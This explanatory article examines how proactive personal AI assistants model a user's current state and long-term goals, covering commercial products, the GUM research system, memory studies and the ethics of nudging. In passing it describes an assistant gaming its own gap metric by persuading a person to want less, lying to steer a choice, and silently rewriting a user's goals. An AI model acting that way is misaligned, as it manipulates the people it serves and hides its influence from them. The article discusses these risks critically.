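# How Personal AI Assistants Infer Goals and Wellbeing, and the Risks of Steering Choices

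## Assistants that track a person's goals: the basic ideas

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that keeps information about one person over time and helps with that person's daily life, such as mail, shopping, appointments, money and exercise. Apple bought an early one, Siri, in 2010, and for more than a decade such assistants mostly waited for a command. The assistants that came on sale in 2026 remember what a person mentioned weeks ago and keep working after the person closes the app. Many are also *proactive*, meaning they make suggestions or act without waiting for a request each time. To help someone unasked, an assistant has to estimate how that person is doing and what they want, and it can be wrong about both.

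Daniel Miessler's *We're All Building a Single Digital Assistant* (2026) states the design most plainly. Miessler, who has a background in computer security and builds open-source AI tools, gives the assistant one "prime directive", which is to know the person's current and ideal states and use every available tool to move the person from one to the other. His assistant might establish the current state from a long list of rather intimate details, including heartbeat, level of depression, tone of voice, recent exercise, fights with a partner and friends the person hasn't spoken to.

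Large companies describe a similar ambition in softer words. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* promises an AI that helps people "grow to become the person you aspire to be". In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo expects the real breakthrough to come when assistants understand people's goals and help without a prompt. Her argument is partly about fairness, because rich people have always had human assistants who anticipate their needs, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands.

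### The loop

Miessler's directive implies a cycle:

1. Observe. The assistant collects data such as messages, calendar entries, purchases, and perhaps location or heart rate.
2. Infer. It turns the data into a *current-state model*, a description of the person's present situation, mood, health and activity. From a calendar with meetings until nine and no sign of a meal, it might infer that the person hasn't eaten.
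3. Compare. It sets that description against a *goal record*, which holds what the person wants in the long run, whether the person wrote it or the assistant inferred it. The *ideal state* is the condition that the assistant treats as its target.
4. Act. It suggests, reminds, buys or rearranges something to narrow the gap, or it leaves the person alone.
5. Observe again, and revise.

The current-state model and the goal record both belong to the *user model*, which is everything the assistant stores or infers about the person.

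A thermostat runs the same loop. It measures the room, compares the reading with the setting, switches the heating on or off and measures again. But no sensor can measure loneliness as directly as a thermometer measures temperature. The owner of a thermostat can also set the target as a number, whereas Miessler concedes that most people don't know what their ideal state is. His own system includes an interview to draw it out, and the answers go into a set of files he calls TELOS. A person's ideal state also may not match their *wellbeing*, meaning how well their life goes for them. For example, people sometimes badly want a promotion that then makes them miserable.

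Advice can also change what people want, whereas heating a room doesn't change what temperature its owner likes. Before any of the 2026 products existed, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) at Google DeepMind wrote in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* that assistants could, over time, influence the goals people pursue through the information and advice they give and the actions they take. In the loop, the "act" step can shift the target as well as the person. An assistant that scores itself on the size of the gap could do well by persuading someone to want less. Gabriel and Manzini conclude that relationships with assistants must preserve people's autonomy and support their ability to flourish, requirements that are hard to build into a control loop.

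Assistants can also fail in a more ordinary way, by relying on outdated information. When OpenAI launched Pulse, an earlier feature that sent users a daily briefing, *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warned that people might get tips for a project they had already completed. In that case, the assistant's model of the person's current state is out of date. A record of their goals can also become outdated, and the person may take longer to notice.

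### What was on sale in late 2026

The Economist wrote in October that the era of personal agents "may at last have arrived" (*AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*, 2026). Five products give a fair picture of these agents. They differ mostly in what they read and how much they do without being asked.

Meta released Muse in the United States in September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it learns from conversations and from whichever apps the person connects, and runs on its own walled-off computer in the cloud. When a person shares a goal, Muse makes a plan and then "advances the work on its own". Unprompted, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. It checks with the person before sending an email or making a purchase, and a separate program, the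 Sentinel, must approve anything that goes out to the internet. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reported that Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and that Meta says it carries no advertising. Meta also says it doesn't pass people's conversations with Muse to its ad systems.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which *Introducing dots* presents as "always-on agents". At first they were available only to Pro and business customers. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A user gives the dot a goal, connects apps and defines what it may do alone. In OpenAI's everyday examples, a dot catches an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal, or finds that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starts a refund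 request once the owner approves. Since late October, a dot can also text some American users without being messaged first, sending updates that may be relevant to them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). ChatGPT itself now connects to bank accounts, credit reports and health data.

One of OpenAI's launch demonstrations closely resembles Miessler's loop. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Hillary Keverenge, 2026) describes how a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot waits for approval before placing the order. Dots can reach more than 4,000 apps, but they use read-only tools for research they do on their own initiative.

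Google's Gemini Spark starts with an advantage in data. *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) describes an agent that works with the laptop closed and connects to Gmail, Docs and Sheets without setup. *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) lists connections added over the summer to the user's notes and task lists, the grocery service Instacart and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. In that change log, Spark takes initiative through schedules that monitor topics such as news, finance and local events, which is closer to following standing instructions than to making unprompted suggestions about things like dinner.

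In August, Heath (2026) described Instinct, a start-up's assistant, as invite-only, text-based and unusually proactive at tasks on the web. Within days, SiliconANGLE's *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M* (2026) put the company's valuation at $2.5 billion. Instinct may read more of a user's data than the other four assistants. Vellum, an AI company, lists email, messaging, screen, audio and location among Instinct's connections in a guide that draws on Instinct's site and legal documents.

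OpenClaw is free and open-source, and its users run it on their own machines or on a cheap rented server. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a foundation now looks after the project. Mithun MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who kept throwing out food he had forgotten about. Kurian is building an OpenClaw module called Pantry Brain that scans groceries by barcode, tracks expiry dates and reminds him to use things up. Miessler thinks OpenClaw moved assistants a little way towards proactivity. The user tells it some things they care about, and the program saves them in a text file, a very basic record of goals, and checks on them regularly.

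People can already buy parts of this loop. Available assistants can observe mail, calendars and spending, but their observation of the body and the home is patchier. In August, Mark Zuckerberg described an agent that monitors his sleep and watches him train, as Fortune (2026) reported, but he did so in an essay about where Meta is heading, and none of the launch examples above depends on such monitoring. Some inference is also available. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a memory system called Dreaming, which synthesises information from past conversations and updates it as the user's life changes. Assistants can clearly act for the user too, with approval steps around payments and messages.

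The comparison step is the least developed. In the advertised cases, the assistant compares a fact with a want that almost nobody would dispute, such as a lower bill or a refund. None of these cases involves a request that undermines one of the person's goals. To handle such a request, the assistant needs a policy for weighing it against the goal, and "move the person towards the ideal state" is not specific enough to be one.

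Miessler's own system shows a similar split between what exists and what he imagines. His assistant, Kai, already gathers and sorts research for him and answers over Telegram and iMessage. It can use 418 workflows, as well as files about his health, finances and goals. The most emotional scenes he describes are imagined. Miessler says he has no children, but in one scene Kai interrupts a conversation to report that someone is following his daughter home and that help has already reached her. He thinks everyone will have assistants like this within two years.

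Companies have a commercial reason to keep developing assistants that message users unprompted. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026) thinks proactivity will make this generation of assistants succeed where earlier ones failed. People often can't think what to ask of a tool that can do anything, and a well-timed ping gets them started and then keeps them using it. Instinct pinged its users from the start. Siegler also thinks people will switch an assistant off if it sends too many messages or reveals that it knows too much. Companies therefore have much more reason to avoid annoying their users than to worry about suggestions that people enjoy and later regret.

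### Preferences, nudges and autonomy

*Steering*, used here as a neutral term, is any act or omission by which an assistant shifts what a person chooses, intentionally or not. The dot that offered two deliveries steered its user, and a dot that offered none would also steer a user who had come to rely on the prompt. Whether steering is welcome depends on several older ideas from economics and philosophy.

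Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an assumption called *revealed preference* that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s. On this assumption, a man who buys a pastry at the station every morning wants the pastry more than the money. A *reflective preference* is what a person endorses after calm consideration. The same man, planning his week on a Sunday, may sincerely say that he would rather give up the pastries. It isn't obvious that his reflective preference should take priority, because although people regret many purchases, they also make resolutions they would drop if anyone tried to enforce them.

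Miessler's essay contains a small example of the conflict, apparently by accident. He illustrates how predictable human wants are with his Diet Coke: when it runs out, he would like another, so the assistant should order one. The assistant in this example acts on revealed preference and never consults the ideal state that is supposed to govern everything it does. If someone had written "less caffeine" in the goal record, ordering the refill would conflict with the prime directive.

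*Choice architecture* is the way options are presented to a person: their order, their number, when they appear, and what happens by default. Stocking sweets beside a supermarket till is a decision about choice architecture. A *nudge* is a change to the presentation that predictably alters choices without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Moving fruit to the till is a nudge, but taxing sweets is not, because the tax raises their price.

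The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised both terms in their 2008 book *Nudge*, but they had set out the underlying argument in 2003 under the name *libertarian paternalism*. The idea is to arrange choices so that people end up better off, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The standard example is automatic enrolment in a workplace pension, with an easy way to leave. Their argument starts with a cafeteria director who learns that the order of the dishes affects what customers take. She can arrange the dishes to benefit customers, at random, or to harm them. Thaler and Sunstein argue that it is hard to object to the first option, because the dishes have to be in some order.

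An assistant that shows a list of restaurants is in the cafeteria director's position, since one of them has to come first. The argument that some order is unavoidable covers less of what a *proactive* assistant does. An assistant can refrain from texting someone at nine in the evening, so the decision to interrupt needs a separate justification.

*Autonomy* is a person's capacity to run their own life for reasons they accept as their own. For example, a woman exercises autonomy when she compares rents and chooses the more expensive flat because it is near her mother, even if the move turns out badly.

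A working definition of *paternalism* is interfering with or overriding a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. A husband who quietly cancels his wife's cigarette order to protect her health acts paternalistically. Thaler and Sunstein use the word more loosely, for attempts to influence choices for the chooser's benefit, so a pension default is paternalistic in their sense but may not be in the stricter one.

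*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's ability to decide based on reasons. A shopping site does this with a countdown clock that restarts every time the customer reloads the page. Manipulation depends on how the influence works and paternalism on its motive, so one act can be both, as when someone guilt-trips a friend into going to the gym. Philosophers disagree about the boundaries of both concepts.

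### Mara's Thursday night

Mara is an invented user of a proactive assistant. She has told it that she wants to finish a part-time degree, sleep more and save money. On Thursday night she asks it to order takeaway and queue a series.

The request is clear, and the voice assistants of ten years ago would have tried to carry it out and thought no more about it. An assistant with a goal record has a good deal to settle first. It can't escape these decisions by simply doing as she asks, because that answers most of them too:

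1. Do Mara's goals bear on this request at all? She asked for food and television and gave no sign of wanting advice. The assistant could bring up her goals only when she does.
2. What may it look at? Her bank balance, her course deadlines and last night's sleep would all help. But perhaps she connected her bank account to catch rising bills, and never imagined that the assistant would consult it about dinner.
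3. How is she tonight? She could be exhausted, ill, celebrating a good mark or avoiding an essay. The same eight or nine words fit all of these.
4. What did she mean by her goals? "Save money" might mean a fixed sum by the summer or just less waste. She never said "no takeaways", and she attached no bedtime to "sleep more".
5. Is there a conflict? Takeaway costs more than pasta, but it also frees the time she would have spent cooking, which could go to coursework or to bed. One episode at eight o'clock is a different matter from four at eleven.
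6. If there is a conflict, which preference counts? Her request is the best evidence of what she wants now. Her goals are evidence of what she wants on reflection, though she might, on reflection, be entirely in favour of lazy Thursdays.
7. Should the assistant raise it, and when? It could speak before placing the order, after the first episode, or on Sunday when she looks at her budget. It could also say nothing.
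8. What form should the intervention take? Listing a cheaper restaurant first is a nudge. So is switching off autoplay, if she can easily switch it back on. Asking whether she still wants an early night gives her a reason and leaves the decision with her. Refusing the order for her own good would be paternalism, and telling her falsely that the kitchen has closed would be manipulation as well.
9. What should it store afterwards? If she orders the food and watches until one in the morning, the assistant could treat that as evidence that she cares less about sleep and savings than she said. It would then be editing her long-term goals on the strength of one tired evening, quite possibly without telling her.

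## How an assistant infers a person's current state

Mara is tired, but her assistant can't see that. It has to estimate how she is tonight from her message, what she typed in earlier conversations, and perhaps data from her calendar, bank feed and watch.

A research system built mostly at Stanford shows how a program can estimate a person's current state, in enough detail to see where the process goes wrong. Commercial assistants infer this state more loosely from their chat memories, and phones and watches add evidence about the body.

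### The General User Model

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a General User Model (GUM), which builds a picture of someone from what they do on a computer. The picture consists of plain English sentences called propositions. For example, while one of the researchers was drafting the paper, that researcher's GUM included the proposition that its user was "struggling with the technical evaluation of GUMs", with a confidence of 0.5. Each proposition also has a decay score for how quickly it goes out of date, and a link to the observations behind it.

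The system works in five steps:

1. Observe. When the user types or clicks, a program takes a screenshot, and a model that can read images writes down what was on the screen and what the user did. The system can also take in notifications, emails and text files.
2. Audit. A language model checks whether the person would expect this information to go into a user model. It considers what kind of data it is, whom it concerns and who would receive it, and looks up what the GUM already holds about the person's habits of sharing. A bank password should fail this check.
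3. Propose. A language model first writes an explanation of what the observation suggests, then a proposition, then a confidence from 1 to 10. From screenshots of someone switching between a draft paper and an ice cream video, it wrote "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing."
4. Retrieve. The program searches for older propositions related to the new one. A keyword search finds candidates, and a language model sorts them into identical, similar and unrelated.
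5. Revise. A language model rewrites the old and new propositions together and gives the result a new confidence, which can go down if they conflict. A proposition that falls to zero stays in the store, but ordinary searches no longer return it.

The decay score is meant to stop old propositions from crowding out recent ones. "User is eating ice cream" is out of date within minutes, whereas "User is a PhD student" holds for years. During retrieval, the program multiplies a proposition's relevance by e^(−2αt), where α is the decay score and t is the proposition's age in days. If α is 0.1, the proposition keeps 82% of its weight after a day and 25% after a week. Anyone who builds on the design will first have to settle which way the score runs, because the paper is inconsistent. An early example gives the PhD student proposition a score of 1.0 because that fact decays slowly, but with that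 score the formula would leave it only 14% of its weight after a day.

To test the system's accuracy, the researchers had 18 people each give it the last 200 emails from their main Gmail inbox. Each participant then judged whether 30 propositions were accurate, ten from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions. They judged 76% of the full system's propositions accurate, including all those with the top confidence of 10. The full system's propositions covered a range of confidence levels, so the 76% figure doesn't apply to an assistant that acts only on its most confident beliefs.

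The cut-down versions were right about as often as the full system. The version without the Retrieve step was right 73% of the time, and the version without Retrieve or Revise was right 74% of the time. Participants still preferred the full system's propositions in 62% of head-to-head comparisons. The researchers' main claim for the extra steps is that they improve calibration, meaning how closely the stated confidence matches how often a proposition is true. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), where lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and the version without Retrieve scored 0.36.

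That is a big improvement, but to a fairly modest level. A program that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have had a Brier score of about 0.18. In a second study, five people used Gumbo, a proactive assistant that runs on the GUM, and let the system observe their screens for five days. Accuracy was similar, at 79%, but the Brier score rose to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a program would have scored by always answering 0.5. Most of the error came from low confidence in true propositions. Underconfidence is the safer mistake for an assistant, but it means a low confidence score is only weak evidence that a proposition is false.

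A sample of 18 people is enough to show that the method can draw sensible conclusions from real inboxes, but far too small to estimate an error rate for the public, especially as the median age was 26 and most participants came from an academic institution. The perfect result at top confidence is also weaker evidence than it looks. For example, if 18 of the 180 propositions had a confidence of 10, finding no errors among them would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 15%. Shaikh and colleagues also mention a handful of propositions that were both confident and wrong.

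It also isn't clear how useful an "accurate" proposition is. One that passed the test described a participant as aware that investing carries risks, which must be true of most adults. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people readily accept vague character sketches as accurate descriptions of themselves. One participant, apparently praising the system, suggested that people use it instead of asking for zodiac signs.

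The audit step missed some privacy problems. Participants flagged seven of the 180 propositions as breaches of their privacy, and one person objected to seeing friends named. In the screen study, the audit allowed the system to store a sensitive inference about a participant because that person had discussed the topic with other people, but telling a friend about something doesn't mean agreeing to let a program keep a record of it.

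### What chat assistants remember

A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations. The product around it stores text about the user and later adds some of that text to the model's *context*, which is everything the model receives before it answers. This doesn't change the model itself. If the stored text includes "User is vegetarian", the model receives that line along with a request for dinner ideas, much as if the user had typed it again.

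ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, was a list of notes that the model wrote during conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains how the company then moved to a background process that goes through many past chats and keeps rewriting a summary of them. The first version of this process, in April 2025, supplemented the notes. The June 2026 version builds the memory largely from the chats, so it can include things that a user mentioned in passing.

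OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources that ChatGPT's memory can use: past chats, saved notes, the user's instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches them only when personal context is likely to improve the answer. It may also use a remembered detail in a web search, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary leaves out some details, so ChatGPT can rely on something that the user won't find there.

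According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, its assistant, Claude, now keeps short files on separate topics and updates them during the conversation. An older version, which a few organisations still use, writes a single summary every 24 hours. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats on request and bring the relevant passages into its context. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns that setting on. This default protects privacy but leaves Claude with less information about the person's current state. If Mara mentioned a bad month of sleep in October, it may be missing from Claude's memory in November, although a search of her old chats could still find it.

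Two teams have examined what ChatGPT stored under the older system of notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 people, mostly Europeans and Americans, who donated their chat histories. Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that just under 5% did among 7,051 memories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they will have missed some oddly worded requests, but only a great many missed requests would change the finding that ChatGPT stored most memories without being asked.

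Most of the memories stayed close to what people had typed. Dash and colleagues used a language model to compare each memory with the user's history, and it classed 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported ones may have come from uploaded files that the judging model didn't see. The memories that went beyond what the user had said were often reasonable conclusions. For instance, when a man asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, the assistant saved a memory that he wanted to improve his energy by adjusting his diet.

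About half of the memories (52%) contained psychological information. Of these, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded an emotion. The older system therefore collected much more material for a goal record than for a current-state model. This makes sense for notes that may be kept for months, since an emotion is usually out of date by the next conversation. But an assistant relying on such notes would have a record that Mara wants a degree and very little information about how she feels on Thursday night.

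### Mood, stress and sleep

Phones and watches can give an assistant some evidence of a person's current state. Developers usually collect data from people whose state they already know from a questionnaire, a clinician or a sleep laboratory, then train a model to predict that state from the data alone. In text, the model can use word choice, subject and the time of the message. In speech, it can use pitch, pace, volume and pauses. A phone can log when its screen is on, how fast its owner types, how far they travel and how often they make calls. A watch measures movement and pulse, including small variations in the time between heartbeats.

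These signals are all indirect. A wristband records someone as asleep largely because they are still and their pulse has slowed, so it can record an hour of lying awake in the dark as sleep. The time between heartbeats varies less under stress, but alcohol, illness and hard exercise can have the same effect. Someone who goes out less and calls fewer friends may be depressed, or may just be staying in because of bad weather.

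*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older person who misses a dose of medication. The person may have forgotten, been confused, had side effects, or decided not to take it. The assistant has the same record in each case, but another reminder helps only if the person forgot. Ding and colleagues want assistants to consider several explanations, assign a probability to each, and let the person correct the assistant.

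A general-purpose language model can interpret readings like these without special training. One of the GUM's authors gave the GUM exercise logs and step counts as plain text files, and it inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that the author was putting a paper deadline ahead of exercise. During the screen study, it inferred that one participant might be stressed by unread email and that another was unhappy at work. Both marked the inference as correct, and the first said it felt validating. These results are encouraging, but Shaikh and colleagues relied on the participants' own judgments and did not measure stress separately, and people who have just read that they seem stressed may be more inclined to agree.

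A stronger test compares the estimate with a clinician's rating or a validated questionnaire, one already checked against other evidence. Even then, a result that looks good across a group can be nearly useless for one person. Suppose a phone's estimate of mood has a correlation of 0.4 with scores on a depression questionnaire. In a study of several thousand people, those with the lowest estimated mood would clearly have worse depression scores on average. But the estimate would account for only 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in scores between people. For an individual, it would reduce the typical error by only about 8% compared with guessing the average score.

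Yes-or-no detectors can also produce mostly false alarms when few users have the condition. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 of whom are depressed, a detector that flags 80% of people with depression and clears 80% of people without it would correctly flag 80 users and wrongly flag 180. About 69% of the people it flagged would be false alarms, yet a developer could truthfully advertise "80% accuracy". The same arithmetic applies to any assistant that screens all its users.

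### Mara's late nights

The same arithmetic works for a single person. Suppose the assistant is estimating whether Mara has a lasting sleep problem rather than the occasional bad night. Before it considers tonight's evidence, it puts the probability at 0.3, which is called the *prior*. It then detects that she is using a screen late at night. It estimates that the probability of detecting this is 0.8 if she has a sleep problem and 0.4 if she doesn't, since plenty of people who sleep well also stay up watching a series.

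Bayes' rule combines these numbers into a new probability, the *posterior*:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

The late night has raised the probability of a lasting sleep problem by about half, but Mara still probably doesn't have one. If an assistant started suggesting insomnia remedies, she probably wouldn't need them.

Now suppose the assistant learns it is exam week. Nearly all students stay up late before exams, so the two probabilities might become 0.9 and 0.85. The posterior is then 0.27 / 0.865, or about 0.31, which is close to the prior of 0.3. The same late night no longer provides much evidence about Mara's sleep, because the exam explains it well enough.

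Shaikh and colleagues ran an informal version of this experiment with a real user model, a GUM. One of them had a few hours left before a paper deadline and asked a language model that could read the GUM's propositions whether it was a good time for a film. The model took the deadline into account in its answer. When they removed everything about the deadline, the same model approved and recommended some films.

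More data can make this kind of error worse. If the assistant doesn't know about the exams and treats each late night as independent evidence, five in a row raise its estimate of the probability of a sleep problem from 0.3 to 0.93. But the nights share a cause, so the fifth adds hardly any evidence to the first. It would do better to wait until the exams are over, or to ask her.

A system like the GUM prompts a language model for a single confidence score and some written reasoning, but never writes down figures such as 0.8 and 0.4. Mara could read the reasoning and object that it ignores her exams, but she couldn't challenge the assumption that people who sleep well are on their screens late only 40% of the time, because it doesn't appear anywhere.

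### Typical errors

Assistants often mistake a passing interest for a trait. In Dash and colleagues' data, one person typed "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana." That guess is reasonable, but the person could have been choosing a present for someone else. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a similar case, in which its writer once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils and ChatGPT has remembered ever since that the writer doesn't care for them.

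Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT's memory similarly turned temporary symptoms into permanent features of a person's profile, citing a stored note about a persistent dry cough and evening fever. Their counts suggest that this wasn't the usual outcome, since symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory. The system apparently left most symptoms out, but any it stored could remain in the profile long after the person had recovered.

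Assistants can also attribute someone else's activity to the user. Suppose that Mara's flatmate borrows her tablet on half of all nights and watches it until late. Late screen use then has a probability of 0.9 if Mara has a sleep problem and 0.7 if she doesn't, so the posterior probability that she has one is 0.36. An assistant that assumes all the activity is hers will still calculate 0.46. Email can cause the same error without a shared device. One participant in the GUM study found a proposition about their interests that was based on a phishing message and had a confidence they called "decently high". Similarly, if a woman plans meals for her diabetic father, her user model could easily record that she has diabetes.

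Other memories are correct at first but go out of date. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for a dinner recommendation while in Singapore, flies home, and later gets suggestions for restaurants open in Singapore. Its newer memory system is designed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. That should work well for facts with an end date, but a break-up or a return to normal sleep isn't scheduled, and people don't always think to tell their assistant about it.

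The wording of a memory can also hide how weak the evidence was. "User likes Nirvana" gives no sign of uncertainty, so a model that reads it in a later conversation may treat it as fact. The GUM attaches a confidence score to each proposition, but revision can inflate it. In one of the paper's examples, the system holds two propositions with a confidence of 6 out of 10: that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and that the user sent some to a colleague during a meeting. It merges them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. The second observation justifies more confidence that the user likes ice cream, but not certainty that the user is regularly distracted.

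Errors like these can spread because a stored memory may influence later ones. Dash and colleagues found that the overlap between new memories and earlier text rose from 70% to 84% when they included the person's memories from past conversations. The system may be building on its own notes, though people also repeat themselves. Memories can now move between companies as well. In March 2026, Google released a tool that imports them from other assistants into Gemini. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, points out that such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". If one assistant had noted that Mara sleeps badly, the next could receive that note without any mention that exams were the reason.

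## How an assistant learns a person's long-term goals and motives

An assistant that can estimate how tired Mara is tonight may still not know what she wants from the next five years. To fill its goal record, it can ask her to write her goals down or infer them from what she does. Miessler's TELOS files are a thorough example of written goals. Behaviour latticing, a research method from Stanford, tries to infer the motives behind a person's behaviour.

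### Goals the person writes down

*Telos* is an ancient Greek word for an end or purpose. Miessler's version is a collection of text files that the assistant reads before it does anything else. PAI's *Personal AI Infrastructure*, the website of his open-source project, lists more than 50 files in six groups:

- Identity: the person's mission, beliefs and ways of understanding the world.
- Pursuit: goals, projects, strategies, challenges and problems.
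- Learning: books, ideas, predictions and lessons learned.
- Current state: recent activity, finances and social life.
- Ideal state: how the person would like their health, creative work, freedom, money, relationships and daily rhythms to be.
- Context: restaurants, films, bands and other tastes.

A copy of the TELOS instructions on mcp.directory also includes a file for past traumas.

In an extract that Miessler published as *Telos*, each entry has a number, and each strategy names the problem it addresses. Two of his missions would not help an assistant much with everyday tasks such as ordering dinner. One is to increase human flourishing by helping people find and pursue their own purpose. The other is to transfer or store his mind, and that of someone he calls B, in a form they can upload into a digital life.

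A blogger who writes as izzyizzyi has adapted the system for more ordinary purposes, with four missions covering work, friends, love and intellectual life. Each goal serves a mission, and each strategy serves a goal. The blogger dictates passing reflections into a log and uses it to revise the summaries every week. Claude can suggest changes but can't make them without approval. Each month it also reviews how the blogger spent their time. It uses the goals to rank incoming tasks, so the goal record affects what the blogger sees first each morning, even before the blogger asks for advice.

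Most people don't know their ideal state, so Miessler uses an interview to help them describe it. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Inside Nathan's Second Brain*, he listed questions such as what an ideal day looks like, what you see when you wake up, and what an ideal month, year, or life in ten years would be. He prefers a description of a way of life to a target sum of money. He finds that the answers expose a gap between "the story I'm telling myself about what I want" and what he really wants. The assistant can also start an interview when it isn't sure about a goal.

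The host, Nathan Labenz, had already given his assistant a searchable archive of five years of emails, calls and messages, but he still felt "intimidated" by the idea of describing an ideal state. His reaction suggests the interview is at best a partial remedy. Good questions can help someone think, but the answers still depend on self-knowledge that Miessler believes most people lack.

### What written goals miss

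Written goals are often vague. Labenz had one ideal ready, to spend less time at the computer and more time exercising and being outside, but he gave no amounts and didn't say what he would give up. Miessler makes some of his goals more exact. His system tracks a target for how often he contacts his family and lowers a score when he misses it. But he doesn't want the score to rise if an automated job messages all his friends, because they value the effort. The number of messages is easy to count but doesn't quite measure what he cares about.

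Goals can also conflict, even within a single sentence. The blogger izzyizzyi's work mission is to have jobs they are passionate about and enough money never to worry. A person can want both for years without difficulty, but an assistant comparing two job offers would have to decide how much salary a more interesting job is worth, which the mission doesn't specify.

Sometimes the record omits something that matters. The same blogger's love mission describes a deeply good person who is a true partner, reliable and intellectually challenging. One example the blogger gives of a question for the system is whether to go on a third date with someone who "looks ideal on paper" but whom they're "just not feeling". An assistant that only checked this person against the mission would recommend the third date.

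People also write down aspirations they don't intend to act on soon. Someone who writes "learn Italian" may mean only that it would be nice to speak it. An assistant that takes this as a commitment could book weekly classes and treat each missed one as a failure. On the podcast, Miessler said he would like to be rich enough to fly around giving money away, and admitted that some of the appeal was ego. He puts scenes like this in his files. An assistant can learn about him from them, but it would be a mistake to treat them as instructions for the near future.

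Finally, goals go out of date. TELOS keeps dated backups and a log of changes, and Miessler's scores decay when he hasn't updated the relevant files. The decay should flag neglected files, but it will miss a goal that he keeps renewing out of habit and will lower the score of one that he wrote carefully ten years ago and still holds.

A written goal record can also contain a good deal of inference when the assistant helps write it. izzyizzyi noticed that Claude's phrasing often ended up in the summaries, close enough to the intended meaning that it didn't seem worth correcting. These small differences can add up over months as the person rereads the summaries and starts to treat the wording as their own.

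### The inversion problem

Inference is appealing because people don't have to know or explain what they want. But many different wants can produce the same behaviour, which makes inference difficult.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner can't resist Doritos and buys a few small bags as a compromise between the self that wants them and the self that doesn't. The pantry gradually replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more of those. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but its manufacturer promised it would learn what the owner prefers. An assistant that reorders Miessler's Diet Coke whenever it runs out works in much the same way.

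Kleinberg and colleagues use the term *inversion problem* for any task where the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so the program has to work backwards to it from behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's crew can work out a distance from the time a sound takes to return only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salt affect the speed of sound in water. Similarly, a program needs a theory of how people end up buying things they don't want before it can infer their preferences from their purchases. More purchase data would help it predict purchases but wouldn't supply that theory.

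Kleinberg and colleagues also cite an audit of Facebook, which found that its Feed algorithm in the United States ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even after accounting for how interested users were in the content. The auditors found a similar pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. When asked, users valued both groups' posts about equally. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the bias to automatic clicking, because Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, didn't show the same bias.

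The survey answers alone would be weak evidence because people may not admit to preferring their own group. A laboratory experiment is better evidence because it changed how people chose instead of asking them about it. When experimenters added time pressure, people's choices seemed to become more biased. An assistant that learns from quick taps could pick up habits its user would reject on reflection.

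The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* explains that Mindermann and Armstrong proved that nobody can recover a person's motives from behaviour without knowing how rational the person is. Behaviour depends on both what a person values and how they turn those values into choices. Someone who always picks the best option by their own values would therefore act the same in every situation as someone with exactly opposite values who always picks the worst option by their own values.

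A man who buys a pastry every morning might love pastries and be good at getting what he wants, or hate them and be consistently bad at getting what he wants. Almost everyone would rely on what they already believe about people to dismiss the second explanation. The proof holds even if the observer knows how the person would respond to every possible situation, and preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. It is harder to settle the more realistic question of whether the man simply likes pastries, or likes them a little and has weak self-control at eight in the morning.

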